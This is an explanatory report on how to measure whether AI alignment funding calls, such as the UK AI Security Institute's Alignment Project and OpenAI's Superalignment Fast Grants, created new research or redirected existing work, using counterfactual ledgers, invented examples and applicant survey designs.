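# Measuring whether alignment funding calls created new research or redirected existing work

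## Alignment funding calls and the question of what would have happened anyway

The UK government's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from its AI Security Institute, defines AI alignment research as the study of how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Since 2015, foundations, governments and AI companies have paid for part of this research through funding calls, which are public invitations to apply for money to research topics the funder has named. Each call produces a list of winners and, a few years later, a list of papers, but these lists don't show how much of the research exists because of the money. Some winners would have done the same work with other funding or at a later date, and some dropped other useful research to take the grant.

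### How a call runs

Funders start by publishing topics, sometimes in great detail. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of this research, named 21 research areas for its 2025 call and wrote a separate guide to them, *TAIS RFP* (2025). One area is "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would stop an AI system that was trying to sabotage its developers. A proposal in that area had to specify the tasks, the safeguards and a strong team of attackers.

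Applicants usually send a short expression of interest first. Reviewers draw up a shortlist, the people on it write full proposals, and a panel picks the winners. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set an application window of 30 July to 10 September 2025 and promised first answers a week later. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* then gave shortlisted applicants four weeks with a "research sponsor" to finish the full application. During those weeks, the Institute's staff helped them rework their plans and budgets. A call can therefore change what researchers intend to do before anyone is funded, which makes the call's effect harder to measure.

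### The main calls since 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, issued the first alignment funding call in early 2015, after Elon Musk gave it $10 million. It received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it named 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The winners ranged from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which already worked on aligning superintelligent systems, to a Stanford study of AI's economic effects.

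In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a solicitation that offered $20 million over two fiscal years, with about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, and research on defending systems against adversaries. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, several of them on self-driving vehicles, robots or power systems. A second deadline followed in January 2024.

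OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced in 2023 that the company and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, were putting up $10 million for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could ask for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI required no earlier experience in alignment and did not say how many awards it planned to make. One winner put the acceptance rate "below 2%" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), though grantees have an interest in reporting a low rate. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and by May OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* recounts. Researchers who want the review scores from that call may now have trouble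 finding who holds them.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) had the largest planned budget of the calls, roughly $40 million over five months, for grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The grants could pay for anything from access to commercial AI models to founding a new research organisation. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and applications closed on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the total it awarded, but Good Ventures lists individual grants, such as $1.1 million to the non-profit Redwood Research for collaborations with outside researchers.

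The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. By February 2026 the coalition had increased the funding to £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

A second round has not opened, so there are no second-round awards to count. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that one would open in the summer of 2026. But by mid-August the AI Security Institute said on the project's site, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic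 grant programmes.

The large number of applications to these calls mostly shows that researchers want money, not that the calls create research. Someone who would do the project anyway has as much reason to apply as someone who could not start without the grant, and perhaps a better chance of winning, because the plan is already mature.

### Three papers and a missing number

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, runs a small machine-learning group at a university and wins $300,000 from a call. Over the next three years, her group publishes three alignment papers that thank the funder, and the funder counts all three in its annual report.

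What the grant caused is a difference:

*effect of the grant = papers she wrote with it − papers she would have written without it*

The second term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. Here are four invented versions of Ines's life without it.

| Without the grant, Ines would have... | Alignment papers without it | Papers the grant caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
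| stayed with her old topic, medical imaging | 0 | 3 |
| run a smaller project on departmental money | 1 | 2 |
| won the same sum from another funder | 3 | 0 |
| joined an AI company's safety team and published more | 4 | −1 |

An outsider sees the same thing in every row: one grant and three papers. Reading the papers more closely doesn't help, and neither would a longer list, because the missing number concerns a life Ines did not lead. (Counting papers is also crude. It ignores whether the work came earlier, had only a new name, or cost the world something in medical imaging.)

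No method can recover the missing number for Ines herself, but an evaluator can sometimes estimate an average for many grantees by looking at similar researchers who did not get the money. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how similar the two groups are.

Real grants raise the same difficulty. The Oxford award supports a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda "formed the core of the proposal", according to the University of Oxford. The agenda existed before the award, and he planned to pursue it for his doctorate in a group that already did AI safety work. This suggests the research would have gone ahead anyway. But the announcement doesn't rule out that the grant may have paid for the studentship or the computing, or that he may have written the agenda because OpenAI had announced a call.

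The 60 winners of the Alignment Project presumably differ a good deal in how much their work depended on the grant. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build what it calls Scientist AI, would probably try to build it without this grant, although perhaps more slowly. Another grant went to a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour and are now applying those tools to AI systems. It is easier to imagine them working on something else without the grant. These are guesses based on what the recipients do, and an evaluation needs stronger evidence.

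The counterfactual also has to include other funders. Surya Ganguli of Stanford is among the Alignment Project's winners, and Open Philanthropy lists him as a recipient in an earlier call, which paid out $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning systems. If one funder would have covered the work whenever the other did not, the second grant mainly saved the first funder money, and it added research only if that funder spent the savings on more research.

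Some funders try to address this problem in their rules. For its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme with grants of up to £200,000, the AI Security Institute asks on its *Grants* page for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The rule may put off a few people with secure money elsewhere, but applicants know which answer will help them get funded, so their assurances are weak evidence of what they would have done without the grant.

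### The effect of a grant and the effect of a call

The comparison so far has been between Ines with the grant and Ines without it, with the call issued in both cases. A funder may also want to know what would have happened if nobody had issued the call.

In another invented example, Ines writes three alignment papers if she wins the grant. If she applies and loses, she writes two, because by the time she is rejected she has read the literature, recruited a student and drafted a plan she likes. Without the call, she would never have thought about the subject and would have written none. The call therefore caused three papers (three minus none), but winning the grant caused only one of them (three minus two). An evaluator who compares winners with rejected applicants finds that one paper and misses the other two, because the call had already changed what the rejected applicants worked on.

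The grant's apparent effect can also be larger than the call's. Suppose Ines would write three papers if she won, none if she lost, because the rejection would sour her on the subject, and one if there were no call. The grant then appears to add three papers, but the call adds only two. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy explains that it added $1,186,000 to FLI's call partly so that talented applicants would not take a rejection badly and lose interest in AI safety.

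Rejected applicants matter because there are so many of them. The Alignment Project turned away at least 740 proposals and funded 60. If one in ten of the rejected teams had thought of its project only because of the call and went on to do it anyway, that would make 74 new projects, more than the Institute funded. The one-in-ten rate is invented for illustration. If instead each team lost two weeks of research to the application and changed nothing else, the call reduced existing research in a way that a list of grants would not show.

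Much of what funders say they want from calls is of this wider kind. The AI Security Institute wrote that it needed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field. In 2015 Open Philanthropy counted two benefits separately, the output of the extra projects and the less tangible value of supporting the field's first formal call. It thought some of the projects were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere, but did not consider this a major concern, partly because of the second benefit. That position is reasonable but also convenient, because nobody measured the second benefit.

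The question is simpler when a funder adds money to an existing call. Before paying for more projects in the FLI competition, Open Philanthropy checked whether Musk was likely to raise the $6 million cap on his contribution. It concluded that he was not, and that the competition would very probably have rejected those proposals without its grant. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project also added to an existing call. The company said that its money created no new programme or selection process and only let the Institute support more vetted projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At the average grant size of £450,000, the money would cover about a dozen projects. The effect of OpenAI's contribution is whatever those teams did differently because of it. That effect doesn't include introducing economists to alignment,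 because those who first heard of it through the call would have done so without OpenAI's money.

The call as a whole has no such clear margin. The money was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, compared with the roughly $20 million that the UK was offering at launch. That much money could plausibly change what researchers work on. But AI systems were improving quickly in the same months, and public attention and other funders' budgets were growing, so a rise in alignment papers after July 2025 would be little evidence that the call had caused it. The missing second round gives evaluators a year without the call to examine, but other changes in the field could also explain any difference they find.

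### What the answer would change

A funder with $10 million to spend on alignment could run another call, pay for fellowships or start a new organisation. Counting papers per dollar may rank these options in the wrong order. In a hypothetical comparison, a $10 million call yields 120 papers and fellowships costing the same yield 60, so the call looks twice as good. But if a quarter of the call's papers and three quarters of the fellows' papers would not have existed otherwise, the call added 30 papers and the fellowships added 45. The call would come out ahead again if it also led rejected applicants to write 20 papers they would not otherwise have written. A new organisation might look worst for years and still be the best use of the money, or it might hire people who would otherwise have won the grants.

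The real percentage could be higher for either calls or fellowships. Established professors have other funders, which ought to lower the added share for calls, but fellows might have found another route into the field, which would lower theirs. Budgets are growing fast enough for the difference to matter. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an overview of funders' budgets in 2026, cites a job posting in which the funder Macroscopic Ventures says it plans to donate $100 million this year.

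The effect a funder needs to measure depends on the decision it faces. A company asked to add £5 million to a running programme needs to know what the last few grants change for their recipients. The AI Security Institute, deciding whether to open a second round at all, needs a broader measure, because cancelling the round would also remove the call's effect on the hundreds of teams that apply and lose.

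## Deciding what counts as new research

Before estimating what a call added, an evaluator has to decide whether to count money, researchers' time, papers, or lasting changes in how people work. Evaluators of innovation policy, who mostly study government grants to companies, have worked on this question for decades, and much of their vocabulary fits alignment grants.

### Input, output and behavioural additionality

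Input additionality is the increase in a recipient's research inputs, such as money and staff, that the support causes. Suppose a university spends £100,000 of its own money on an alignment group, and the group then wins a £450,000 grant. If the university keeps its contribution the same, spending on the group rises by the full £450,000. If it moves £60,000 to the chemistry department, spending on the group rises by only £390,000. *Measuring the Effects of Public Support Schemes on Firms' Innovation Activities* (Falk, 2006) sets a stricter test, under which a recipient must add at least one euro of its own for every euro of subsidy. The university would fail this test in both cases because it doesn't increase its own spending on the group.

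Economists still disagree about whether public money adds to companies' own research spending or replaces it. Cunningham, Gök and Laredo (2012), in *The Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*, cite a review of 74 studies, of which 38 found that it adds, 17 found that it replaces, and 19 found no clear effect. Some of the positive results may be spurious, because firms that already plan to spend more are more likely to win subsidies. The findings also apply poorly to alignment research, because a company has its own research budget to cut, whereas an academic group relies mostly on grants, so a new grant is more likely to replace another funder's money.

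Output additionality is the part of the results, such as papers or patents, that the support caused, as in the subtraction for Ines's papers. Davenport (2017), in *Additionality*, measures a programme against a reference case, and the choice of that case matters a lot. For New Zealand's National Science Challenges, a set of mission-led research programmes, Davenport used the ministry's ordinary way of funding research as the reference case. An evaluator who did the same for the Alignment Project would ask whether it produced more alignment research than the same £27 million would have produced through general science grants, which is a harder test than comparing it with no funding at all.

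Behavioural additionality is a change in how the recipient works. The term dates from 1995, and Gök, in *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, found at least four meanings of it in the literature, ranging from a variant of extra spending to a change in a firm's general conduct. For example, an alignment group might start inviting outsiders to break its safeguards because a grant requires it, and continue after the grant ends. Davenport recalls a New Zealand scheme in which companies gained most from having to write what was in effect a business plan, though they complained bitterly at first. Teams that reworked their plans with the AI Security Institute's staff may have gained something similar, including those that didn't win funding. In Falk's survey, even firms without public support reported such changes, which suggests that applying can be enough to cause them.

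The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* advises evaluators to examine the direction of research as well as its amount. The main purpose of an alignment call is to influence that direction.

### Sorting the funded work

To turn these definitions into a number, an evaluator can sort funded work into five outcomes by asking what the same people would have done without the grant. The researchers in the examples below are invented.

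A cryptographer who has never worked on AI reads a funding call, wins a grant and designs a way for a weak computer to check a powerful model's outputs. Without the money she would have stayed with cryptography, so the research is entirely new. Falk calls this project additionality, meaning the recipient would have cancelled the project without support.

Accelerated work is research that would have happened later without the funding call. For example, a group with a finished plan for catching models that hide their reasoning uses a grant from the call to start this January, instead of waiting for a fellowship next January. Some funders look for such projects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, and invites safety projects that "could be accelerated" by the credits.

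Enlarged work would have happened without the funding, but on a smaller scale. For example, a team that could afford to test a monitoring method on two small models uses the funding to test it on six, one of them large. The AI Security Institute advertises computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", which will often enlarge a project, though some teams could not do their project at all without it.

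Relabelled work is existing research with a new description. For example, a robotics laboratory that has long studied how a machine can tell that its surroundings differ from its training data might win alignment funding by describing the same experiments as detecting misaligned behaviour. An evaluator can identify relabelling by comparing the questions and methods of the old and new papers as well as their vocabulary. The new label may help alignment researchers find the work, but the laboratory would have done the experiments anyway.

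The last outcome is new work that displaces other work. For example, a researcher might win a grant for control evaluations and abandon a half-finished study of how models represent deception. The control evaluations are new, but alignment research has gained only the difference in value between the two projects. Because the abandoned study was never published, the evaluator has to look for it in her earlier plans and drafts.

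Many projects fit more than one of these descriptions. Falk surveyed firms that had applied to Austria's main federal research fund, including 424 with at least one rejected proposal. Of these, 31% cancelled the project, 22% carried it out unchanged and 47% carried out a changed version. Of the firms that changed the project, 62% shrank it, 46% started it later and 66% got their results later, so many projects must have become both smaller and slower. An evaluator therefore does better to divide each project's researcher-years (one person working for one year) among the descriptions than to give the project a single label. The percentages probably don't transfer to university groups, which, unlike firms, usually can't pay for a promising project out of sales.

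### A ledger for 60 projects

The 60 projects and £27 million in the table below are real figures from the Alignment Project. Everything else is invented. Each project takes two researcher-years, 120 in total, and for simplicity has only one outcome.

| Without the grants | Projects | Researcher-years funded | Researcher-years added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The project would not have happened | 18 | 36 | 36 |
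| The project would have happened a year later | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| The project would have been two-thirds the size | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| The project would have happened anyway, perhaps under another name | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Researchers would have continued other alignment projects | | | −10 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 34 |

The 12 enlarged projects took 24 researcher-years, 8 more than they would have taken without the grants. Projects brought forward by a year add nothing in the long run, because the field would have had the same research a year later. Wholly new projects and the extra work on enlarged ones add 44 researcher-years. Subtracting the 10 taken from other alignment projects leaves 34, or 28% of the total.

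The £27 million comes to £225,000 for each of the 120 gross researcher-years and about £794,000 for each of the 34 net ones. Because the staffing figures are invented, the ratio between the two costs, about 3.5, is more informative than either cost. The ratio is also sensitive to classification errors. If the evaluator misjudged five projects and 10 researcher-years in the "anyway" row were really new, the net total would rise to 44 and the cost per net researcher-year would fall to about £614,000.

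Government evaluators do similar accounting. The UK government's *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* tabulates substitution, multipliers and net additionality ratios for economic development, separately for regions and for smaller areas within them. The choice of area matters because a job that moves between two towns in the same region is new to the second town but not to the region. Similarly, if a researcher spends a year on control evaluations instead of interpretability, control evaluations gain a year of work but the total for alignment stays the same.

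This ledger counts only alignment research. It does not subtract the cryptography research that the cryptographer gave up, which is a real loss to a funder who cares about science in general. It also omits whatever the rejected applicants did differently because of the call. Researcher-years measure effort rather than results, and two researcher-years may produce an important result or nothing at all. An evaluator could count papers instead, but would have to wait some years for them.

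### The value of a year

Giving accelerated work a value of zero is a judgment that many people who work on alignment would reject. When the Alignment Project launched, Transformer quoted the complaint that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". If that is right, a result is worth more in 2028 than in 2029.

Let *v* be the value of getting a researcher-year's results a year sooner, as a fraction of the value of a researcher-year that would otherwise never have happened. The ledger has 30 accelerated researcher-years, so

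*net researcher-years = 34 + 30 × v*

One way to choose *v* is to assume that alignment research helps only if it is finished before developers build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose the grant lets a project end in 2028 instead of 2029. If transformative AI arrives before 2028, the project is too late either way, and so is all the other research in the ledger. Otherwise, the grant matters for this project only if transformative AI arrives between the two end dates. So *v* is the probability that it arrives in that year, given that it has not arrived earlier.

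| Invented chance of arrival in the year gained (*v*) | Net researcher-years | Share of 120 | Cost per net researcher-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 34 | 28% | £794,000 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 31% | £730,000 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 36% | £628,000 |
| 1 | 64 | 53% | £422,000 |

Fast Grants offers a precedent for valuing research that happens only a few months sooner. It paid for COVID-19 research during the pandemic and later surveyed its recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 32% of them said the money had sped up their work by "a few months", which was about what the organisers had hoped for while the disease was killing thousands of Americans a day. Another 64% said the work would not have happened at all without the grant, though grantees have reasons to overstate this. Earlier results can also help other researchers start sooner, a benefit the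 formula above leaves out.

The argument against giving acceleration much value uses the same formula. Expecting transformative AI soon does not by itself make *v* large, because *v* depends on the chance that it arrives in one particular year. Even a 30% chance, which is very high for a single year, raises the net share only from 28% to 36%. Delay also has some advantages. A team that starts a year later can study newer models with better tools, and may avoid spending its grant on a problem that has gone away. Starting earlier also may not produce an earlier result if the project has to wait for access to a model or for someone else's method.

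Including *v* in the headline figure also raises a concern about honesty. The evaluator can observe, with difficulty, whether a project started early, but *v* is a forecast about AI. A funder with short timelines can use it to make almost any call look better without learning anything about the grants. It seems best to publish the 34 and the 30 separately so that readers can apply their own *v*. They should apply it to losses too. If the 10 displaced researcher-years were only postponed by a year, readers should subtract 10 × *v* instead of the full 10.

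### When another funder would have paid

Suppose that, without the Alignment Project, a foundation would have paid for 20 of the 30 researcher-years in the "anyway" row. At £225,000 per researcher-year, the grants save the foundation £4.5 million, and the effect of funding those projects depends on what the foundation does with that money.

If the £4.5 million pays for 20 researcher-years of alignment research that nobody would otherwise have done, the net total rises from 34 to 54 researcher-years, or 45% of the funded work. If it pays for a mixture like the one in the ledger, only 28% of that work is additional, and the total rises to about 40. If the foundation spends it on malaria, the total stays at 34, though the money may do a great deal of good.

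A foundation will often give the money it saves to the best proposal it would otherwise have turned down. The Institute's reviewers then have less influence than they appear to, because the strong project they chose was going to happen anyway, and the foundation's staff chose the project that the public money made possible. To find that project, an evaluator can ask winners which other applications they withdrew or grants they declined, then ask those funders what they funded instead.

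Replacement can also happen before a call opens. The AI Security Institute's partners in the Alignment Project include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Transformer noted that ARIA already had a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Some of these partners would presumably have spent part of their contribution on AI safety anyway. If so, the £27 million overstates the new money in the field, and the call partly moved existing money from several funders' selection processes into one.

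The same thing happens inside organisations. Cunningham and colleagues describe an evaluation of the Austrian fund which assumed that very large firms have many alternative projects, so a subsidy may change which project they do rather than whether they do research. A large university group can put its best project forward for a grant and spend its unrestricted money on its second best. Its accounts will show that the grant paid for the best project, even though it was the second best that depended on the grant.

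### The project fallacy

A grant usually pays for part of a longer research programme. The project fallacy is crediting one grant with the whole programme. For example, LawZero's grant from the Alignment Project was at most £1 million, the maximum award. If LawZero eventually builds Scientist AI, the Institute could truthfully list Scientist AI among the projects it funded, but that would not mean the grant produced it.

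In a hypothetical case, a group spends eight years on ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, and four funders pay for two years each. In the eighth year the group publishes a method that AI companies adopt. All four funders report it as a result of their grant, so adding up the reports counts one method four times.

Giving each of the four funders a quarter of the credit makes the shares add up to 100%, but it doesn't measure what any of them changed. If the group would have lost a researcher and published a year later without the third grant, then the grant brought publication forward by a year, which may be worth much less than a quarter of the method. If the group would instead have broken up, the grant caused nearly all of what came afterwards. Two of the four grants could each have been necessary in this way, and both funders could correctly say that the method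 would not exist without their grant. Counterfactual effects don't have to add up to 100%, so an evaluator can't calculate the effect of a whole field's funding by adding up the effects of its grants.

Overlapping support appears to be common, at least among firms. Only 11% of the firms in Falk's data had received no public support for innovation in the previous eight years, and Falk concluded that evaluators should concentrate on portfolios of programmes and how they interact. Alignment has fewer funders, but its researchers also move from one grant to another, and one funder's early grant may be why the next funder took an applicant seriously.

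The review *How Behaviour of Firms Change due to Public Interventions* treats the fallacy as a problem of causal explanation. It recommends process tracing, which follows the chain of events from a grant to a result, and contribution analysis, which checks each link in that chain against other possible causes. Gök similarly proposes going back to every decision after the funding where events could have gone differently. For the invented group, the evaluator would ask who would have left without the third grant, which experiments the group could still have afforded, and whether it had another application pending. The evaluator will probably learn more about this from old budgets, job offers and grant applications than from the final report, which the group wrote for the funder.

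## Asking applicants and reading funders' own reviews

An evaluator can ask researchers what they would have done without a grant. This takes little effort and can reveal plans that never reached a budget or a paper, but the answers can overstate a grant's effect. In the Fast Grants survey that Marginal Revolution reported, almost every recipient said that the money had made the work possible or sped it up, but the organisers had surveyed only winners, after paying them.

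Outside evidence supports some of those answers. The Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a spit test for COVID-19, could not get timely funding from its own School of Public Health. Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that the National Institutes of Health had not funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals. In both cases, an outsider can check that an obvious alternative funder had not provided the money. Most researchers' alternatives aren't documented this way, so an evaluator needs to ask about them before anyone knows who has won.

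### Asking before the decision

The best time to ask applicants what they will do if they aren't funded is after applications close and before the funder announces the winners. Applicants with staff to pay have usually thought about this by then, and future winners and losers answer under the same conditions.

Without the grant, the most likely result is often a smaller or later version of the project, which a yes-or-no question about whether it would go ahead would miss. It is better to list the possible outcomes and ask the applicant to give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The list should include career changes, because applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, as Lundin (2026) observes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

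Applicants should also answer for several amounts of money. Suppose Ines, the invented researcher who applied for $300,000, gives these answers before the decision:

| What Ines's group would mainly do | No grant | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proposed alignment project | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| A half-size version of it | 25% | 60% | 10% |
| Another alignment project of the same size | 5% | 5% | 0% |
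| Medical imaging | 60% | 15% | 5% |

If the half-size version counts as half a project, Ines expects to do 0.275 of a project's worth of alignment research without a grant (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.05). With the full grant she expects to do 0.90, so the grant adds about 0.63 of a project. Half the money would add 0.275. If two researchers both gave these answers, funding one of them in full would add more research than giving each of them half, which would add 0.55 in total.

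A model questionnaire could be short. Every applicant answers the first seven questions before the decision. The last two go out one year later and again after two years.

1. When did you first write down the idea for this project? Had you heard about this call by then?
2. Suppose the funder cancels the call tomorrow for reasons that have nothing to do with your proposal. What will your group mainly be doing in a year? Give each of these a chance, adding up to 100%: the proposed project at full size; a smaller version; a different alignment project; research outside alignment (please name it); a new job or course of study; something else.
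3. Answer question 2 again for a grant of half the amount you requested, and for the full amount.
4. If the project would go ahead without this grant, in what month would it start?
5. Which other funders have you asked, or will you ask, to pay for this work? What is the chance that each says yes?
6. If you win, what will you and your staff stop or postpone?
7. If the funder had never announced this call, what is the chance that you would have planned any alignment project this year?
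8. *(All applicants, later)* Which of the activities in question 2 is your group mainly doing now? If the project went ahead, when did it start, how large is it and who is paying?
9. *(Winners, later)* If the funder had withdrawn the money on the day of the award, what would you be doing now? Use the list in question 2.

Question 2 is about a cancelled call because a cancellation would only take away the money, while a rejection might also put Ines off the subject. Question 7 covers a different counterfactual, in which the call never drew her attention to alignment.

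### Why the answers mislead

The AI Security Institute required Challenge Fund projects to depend on the grant. This put applicants who disclosed that they had a second funder ready at a disadvantage to those who had one but didn't disclose it.

Applicants' claims that they depend on a grant are much less informative when those claims can affect the funding decision. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 50 could not do their project without the grant and 50 could. On the application form, 48 of the first group and 40 of the second say they depend on the grant, so a reviewer who believes such a claim is right 55% of the time (48 out of 88), hardly better than the 50% expected before reading it. If they instead answered on a confidential form that could not affect the decision, perhaps 45 of the first group and 10 of the second would claim dependence, and the claim would be right 82% of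 the time (45 out of 55).

The Challenge Fund's payment rule may have worked against its additionality rule. The Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional cases. A university can usually cover salaries until the money arrives, but a small non-profit that needs the grant to start work may find it harder to start even after winning it.

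The confidential form works only if applicants believe their answers will stay confidential. An outside evaluator should hold the answers, tell applicants that reviewers will never see them, and give the funder only totals. Even then, some applicants will suspect that the funder may look at their answers.

Applicants may understate their need for a grant as well as overstate it. Reviewers also want evidence that a team can deliver, and a group with other funding looks safer than one that would collapse without the grant. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, notes that companies might exaggerate the effect of public support to keep receiving it, or play it down because they don't like to admit dependence. The bias can therefore run either way, so an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming a direction.

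After the decision, winners may be reluctant to tell a funder that its $300,000 changed nothing, because they may expect to apply to the same few alignment funders for the next decade. Even winners who want to be candid may misremember. After three years on a project, Ines may find it hard to imagine that she was ever 60% likely to be doing medical imaging, or she may come to believe that she was always going to work on alignment. Comparing her answers to questions 2 and 9 would show how much her account has changed.

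People who are honest and remember well can also misjudge what would have happened otherwise. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) asked winners and losers of a business plan competition what would have happened if their result had been reversed. The competition, whose winners received $50,000 on average, was an experiment, so McKenzie could compare their answers with the measured effect of winning. Losers judged fairly well how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, although the true effect was so large that they had little room to overestimate it. They greatly overestimated how much winning would have helped the firm grow. Winners overestimated both effects.

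Jakiela and co-authors studied grants and training for young people in Africa and found a more encouraging result, with participants holding very accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected their choice of occupation. The two studies can be reconciled, because people seem to know roughly whether they would have taken up an activity but much less about how well it would have gone. For alignment grants, that favours asking whether Ines would have started the project without the grant over asking how many papers she would have written. Academics may also predict better than new business owners, because they often lose grant competitions and have seen what happens next.

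McKenzie also found, more worryingly for funders, that participants' beliefs did not predict which groups gained most from winning. A funder who uses a survey to decide whether professors or new researchers depend more on its grants could pick the wrong group even if the survey average is about right.

### What rejected applicants did next

Rejected applicants' later work shows what they did without the grant, a situation winners can only imagine, so it offers a check on everyone's predictions. Evaluators of European research programmes have not always used it. Polt and Streicher (2005), in *Trying to capture additionality in Framework Programme 5*, surveyed participants in an EU research programme and found, from their own accounts, substantial additional inputs and changes in behaviour for a majority of them. A later review, *Evaluation of UK Participation in H2020*, surveyed both successful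 and unsuccessful applicants to Horizon 2020, another EU programme.

Falk's survey of Austrian firms directly compares expected with actual responses to rejection. Firms that the fund had never rejected said what they would do if it rejected them, and firms that it had rejected at least once said what they had done.

| After a rejection | Predictions of 1,020 never-rejected firms | Actions of 424 rejected firms |
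| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry out the project unchanged | 15% | 22% |
| Carry out a changed version | 56% | 47% |
| Cancel the project | 28% | 31% |

The firms' predictions were not far off overall, though they underestimated both extremes and too many firms expected to compromise. Their predictions about where the money would come from were much worse. Of the never-rejected firms, 61% said they would look for other public support, but only about a quarter of rejected firms had done so. (The second figure covers about 300 firms and leaves out those that dropped the project.) An evaluator who relied on the 61% figure would conclude that other funders were ready to replace the grant, when most of the rejected firms had not asked them.

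Among firms that changed the project, 74% expected to shrink it and 60% did, while 32% expected to start later and 43% did. Firms therefore overestimated how often they would shrink the project and underestimated how often they would delay it. The same mistake in an alignment survey would overstate how often funding enlarged projects and understate how often it sped them up. The percentages include firms that skipped the question, which is probably why the actual figures are slightly lower than in Falk's later paper.

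The predictions were also less accurate for some firm sizes than the averages suggest. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 12% predicted that they would cancel, and 21% of the rejected ones did. Among those with 100 to 249 employees, the figures were 22% and 13%, though the percentages imply that only 52 rejected firms were in that group. The largest firms ranked as the least likely to cancel in the predictions, but second in the rejected firms' actual behaviour. This resembles McKenzie's finding about rankings.

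Falk treats the gaps as evidence of strategic answering, but the two columns describe different firms. Those that had never been rejected may have had better projects or more money, and they might have responded differently to rejection. Asking the same applicants before and after the decision removes this problem for the losers. Suppose the 300 applicants rejected by an alignment call had, before the decision, given an average chance of 30% that their project would go ahead in some form without the grant, and a year later 45% of the projects had gone ahead. If the winners had given an average of 35%, the evaluator could raise it by the same 15 points, to 50%, and the estimated share of winning projects that depended on the grant would fall from 65% to 50%.

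That correction assumes that winners misjudge their prospects by as much as losers do. Winners may be further off, since a proposal strong enough to win would also have appealed to other funders. A proper comparison of winners and losers has to account for this difference in quality.

Non-response among rejected applicants can matter even more. Suppose only 180 of the 300 reply, and 81 of them (45%) have carried out the project. The true share could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other 120 did, to 67%, if all of them did. People who have left the subject are probably less likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so the true share may be below 45%, but the evaluator can't tell how far below from the replies alone. Looking up the missing teams' papers, preprints and current jobs can narrow the range.

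Even a perfect measure of how much a project depended on its grant would not show whether the grant was a good one. In *Additionality of EU framework programmes*, Luukkonen sorts projects by perceived additionality and strategic value, and questions the routine practice of calling some combinations successes and others failures. One group might truthfully say that it would never have done a project without the grant because the project was its fifth-best idea. Another might say that it would have done its project anyway because nothing else it could do mattered as much. The first answer scores better on a survey, but an alignment funder might still prefer the second project if the money made it much larger.

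### How researchers say extra money would change their work

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided one of these biases by asking people who were not applying for anything and so had nothing to gain from a particular answer. They offered 4,175 US professors a hypothetical grant that could be spent on any research project, and asked for the two most important changes it would let them make in their research. Each professor saw a random amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years.

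| Change | Share of professors choosing it |
| --- | --- |
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Increase speed | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

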